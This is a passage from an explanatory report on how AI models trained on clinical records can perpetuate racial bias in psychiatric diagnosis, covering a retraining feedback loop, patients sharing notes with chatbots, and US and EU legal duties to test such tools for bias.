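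A model that only reproduces the gap in its data could still slow progress in closing it. If the gap started at 10 points and the model made half of the diagnoses, each time reproducing the gap in the previous round's records, the effect would outlast any change in clinicians' own diagnoses. Even if clinicians' gap fell to zero, the records would show a gap of 5 points in the next round and 2.5 in the one after.

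This calculation assumes that developers retrain the model on each new set of records and that clinicians' own judgement does not change, neither of which is certain. The value of *a* is also unknown for psychiatric diagnoses, and the two small models trained on hospital notes often reversed the patterns in those notes. A hospital could test part of the loop by introducing AI-drafted notes in some clinics before others and comparing how the words used about each group of patients change. It could also mark the AI-written passages so that developers can leave them out of later training.

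Patients can also give their records to models directly. KFF found that 41% of people who had used AI for health advice, or 13% of all American adults, had entered personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Companies commonly train chatbots on users' conversations, although some have said that they exclude conversations with their health tools. A patient who pastes in a note may therefore expose the chatbot to a clinician's prejudice during the conversation, and possibly expose a later version through training.

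### Legal duties to test for bias

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule issued under it in 2024 applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and simpler instruments such as paper checklists. Since May 2025, the rule has required providers to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination.

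The rule addresses discriminatory outcomes, but it does not prescribe an audit, a measure of fairness or a permitted gap between groups. It is also hard to apply to LLMs. A risk calculator has a box for race, whereas an LLM may infer race from a name or dialect in a free-text note. A provider that looks only for explicit inputs could miss tools that infer identity this way.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat illness, which leaves out many general-purpose chatbots. In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed mental-health devices based on generative AI, none of which the agency had yet authorised. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends that manufacturers report performance separately by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. This amounts to an outcome audit,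 but the guidance is not binding.

American law also exempts some software that makes recommendations to clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Adam and colleagues' participants could read every call summary and still followed the biased instructions, so the chance to review advice may offer less protection than intended.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, focuses more on how developers build and document a system. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside conformity assessment. Software that triages emergency patients is also high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for biases likely to cause discrimination, take steps to reduce them, and document how they measured potentially discriminatory effects. If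 a system keeps learning after its release, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs become its future inputs, the loop described above.

Under the Act's original timetable, the duties on triage systems start in August 2026 and those on medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. On either timetable, the duties on medical devices do not yet apply in December 2026.

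None of these rules requires developers to compare how a model reasons about different groups, or to publish the counts that would show whether it amplifies prejudice in its training data. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a list of sources does not show how often the text links schizophrenia with Black patients.
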